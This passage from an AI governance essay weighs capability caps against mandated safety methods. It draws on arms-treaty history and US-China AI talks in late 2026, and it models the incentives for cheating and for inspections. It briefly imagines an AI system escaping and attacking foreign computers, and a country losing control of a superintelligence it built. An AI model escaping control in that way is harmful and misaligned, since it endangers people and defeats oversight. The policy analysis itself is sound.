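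Past arms limits worked best on large objects that the other side could count, and governments shifted their efforts to whatever a treaty left out. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the 1972 SALT I freeze counted launchers but not warheads. Under a limit on training compute, developers would similarly put more effort into better algorithms and into giving models more computation after training.

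The biological weapons ban is the best warning about trying to limit research. Small laboratories were easy to hide, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect them. A ban on AI algorithms could fail in the same way if it didn't provide for inspections.

The record also gives a very rough idea of how long limits last. The battleship limits lasted about 14 years. American and Soviet, later Russian, limits on long-range nuclear weapons lasted from 1972 to 2026, with gaps. Together, that is two endings in 68 years, or about 3% a year. In the worked example, if failure meant certain catastrophe, a ten-year cap was better than a mandate only if its yearly chance of failure stayed below about 0.9%. If failure only put the world back where it started, the threshold was about 9%. A cap as durable as these treaties would therefore be better than a mandate in the second case but not the first.

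Two endings are too few for a reliable estimate, and AI differs from weapons in ways that could make a limit more or less likely to hold. Cheating would be more tempting, because secretly building superintelligence might give a country a decisive advantage, which a few extra warheads would not. But the country might also be unable to control what it built, which could give it a reason to comply that did not exist for warheads.

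### Governments and public opinion in late 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the agreement in nearly the same words. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the next round of talks would be in November.

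Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

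The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said competition between the countries would not affect this agreement, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December.

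These agreements resemble the first steps in MIRI's staged plan, but they don't restrict how capable either country's AI may become. A channel for reporting incidents could still help if an AI system escaped and attacked computers abroad, because the government whose company built it could explain the attack before the other government retaliated.

In November the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The controls slow Chinese developers and make it safer for the United States to pause. But Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain, and they will need China's cooperation to do it.

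American politicians would have some public support for a limit, though the 64% agreement with the Statement on Superintelligence came from its organizers' polling, and agreeing didn't commit respondents to anything. Koonin argues that most domestic opposition to AI concerns its energy use and its role in hiring, policing and the media, and that few opponents object to the United States leading its development. A politician who backed a limit could therefore lose voters who had favored it if China seemed to be pulling ahead.

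### Whether method rules face the same rivalry

Rules that require safety methods also slow companies down and cost money, so competition gives companies and countries a reason to avoid them. That reason is usually weaker than it is under a cap, because a company that monitors its agents can still develop more capable ones, which a cap would forbid. Countries also have a reason to share some safety methods with their rivals, since each would be safer if the other made fewer mistakes.

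Rules that require a safety method are harder to check across borders than limits on chips. An inspector can count chips without learning how a company trains its models. To check whether a safety method works, the inspector may need to see the model, the training process and the company's internal tests, which are the secrets a rival would most like to steal. A government could publish a method and ask others to use it, but it would have little way of knowing whether they did.

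Better safety methods could also make a cap harder to maintain. Suppose known methods reduce every risk in the two-country example by a quarter, as they did in the worked example. Building first then carries a 37.5% risk of extinction instead of 50%. This makes a race less dangerous for both countries, but also more attractive. Without inspections, a country would need to be about 72% confident of its rival's restraint before holding back itself, up from 46%. If inspectors caught 80% of attempts to cheat, it would need to be only about 34% confident. Governments that want both a cap and better safety methods therefore have an extra reason to invest in inspections.
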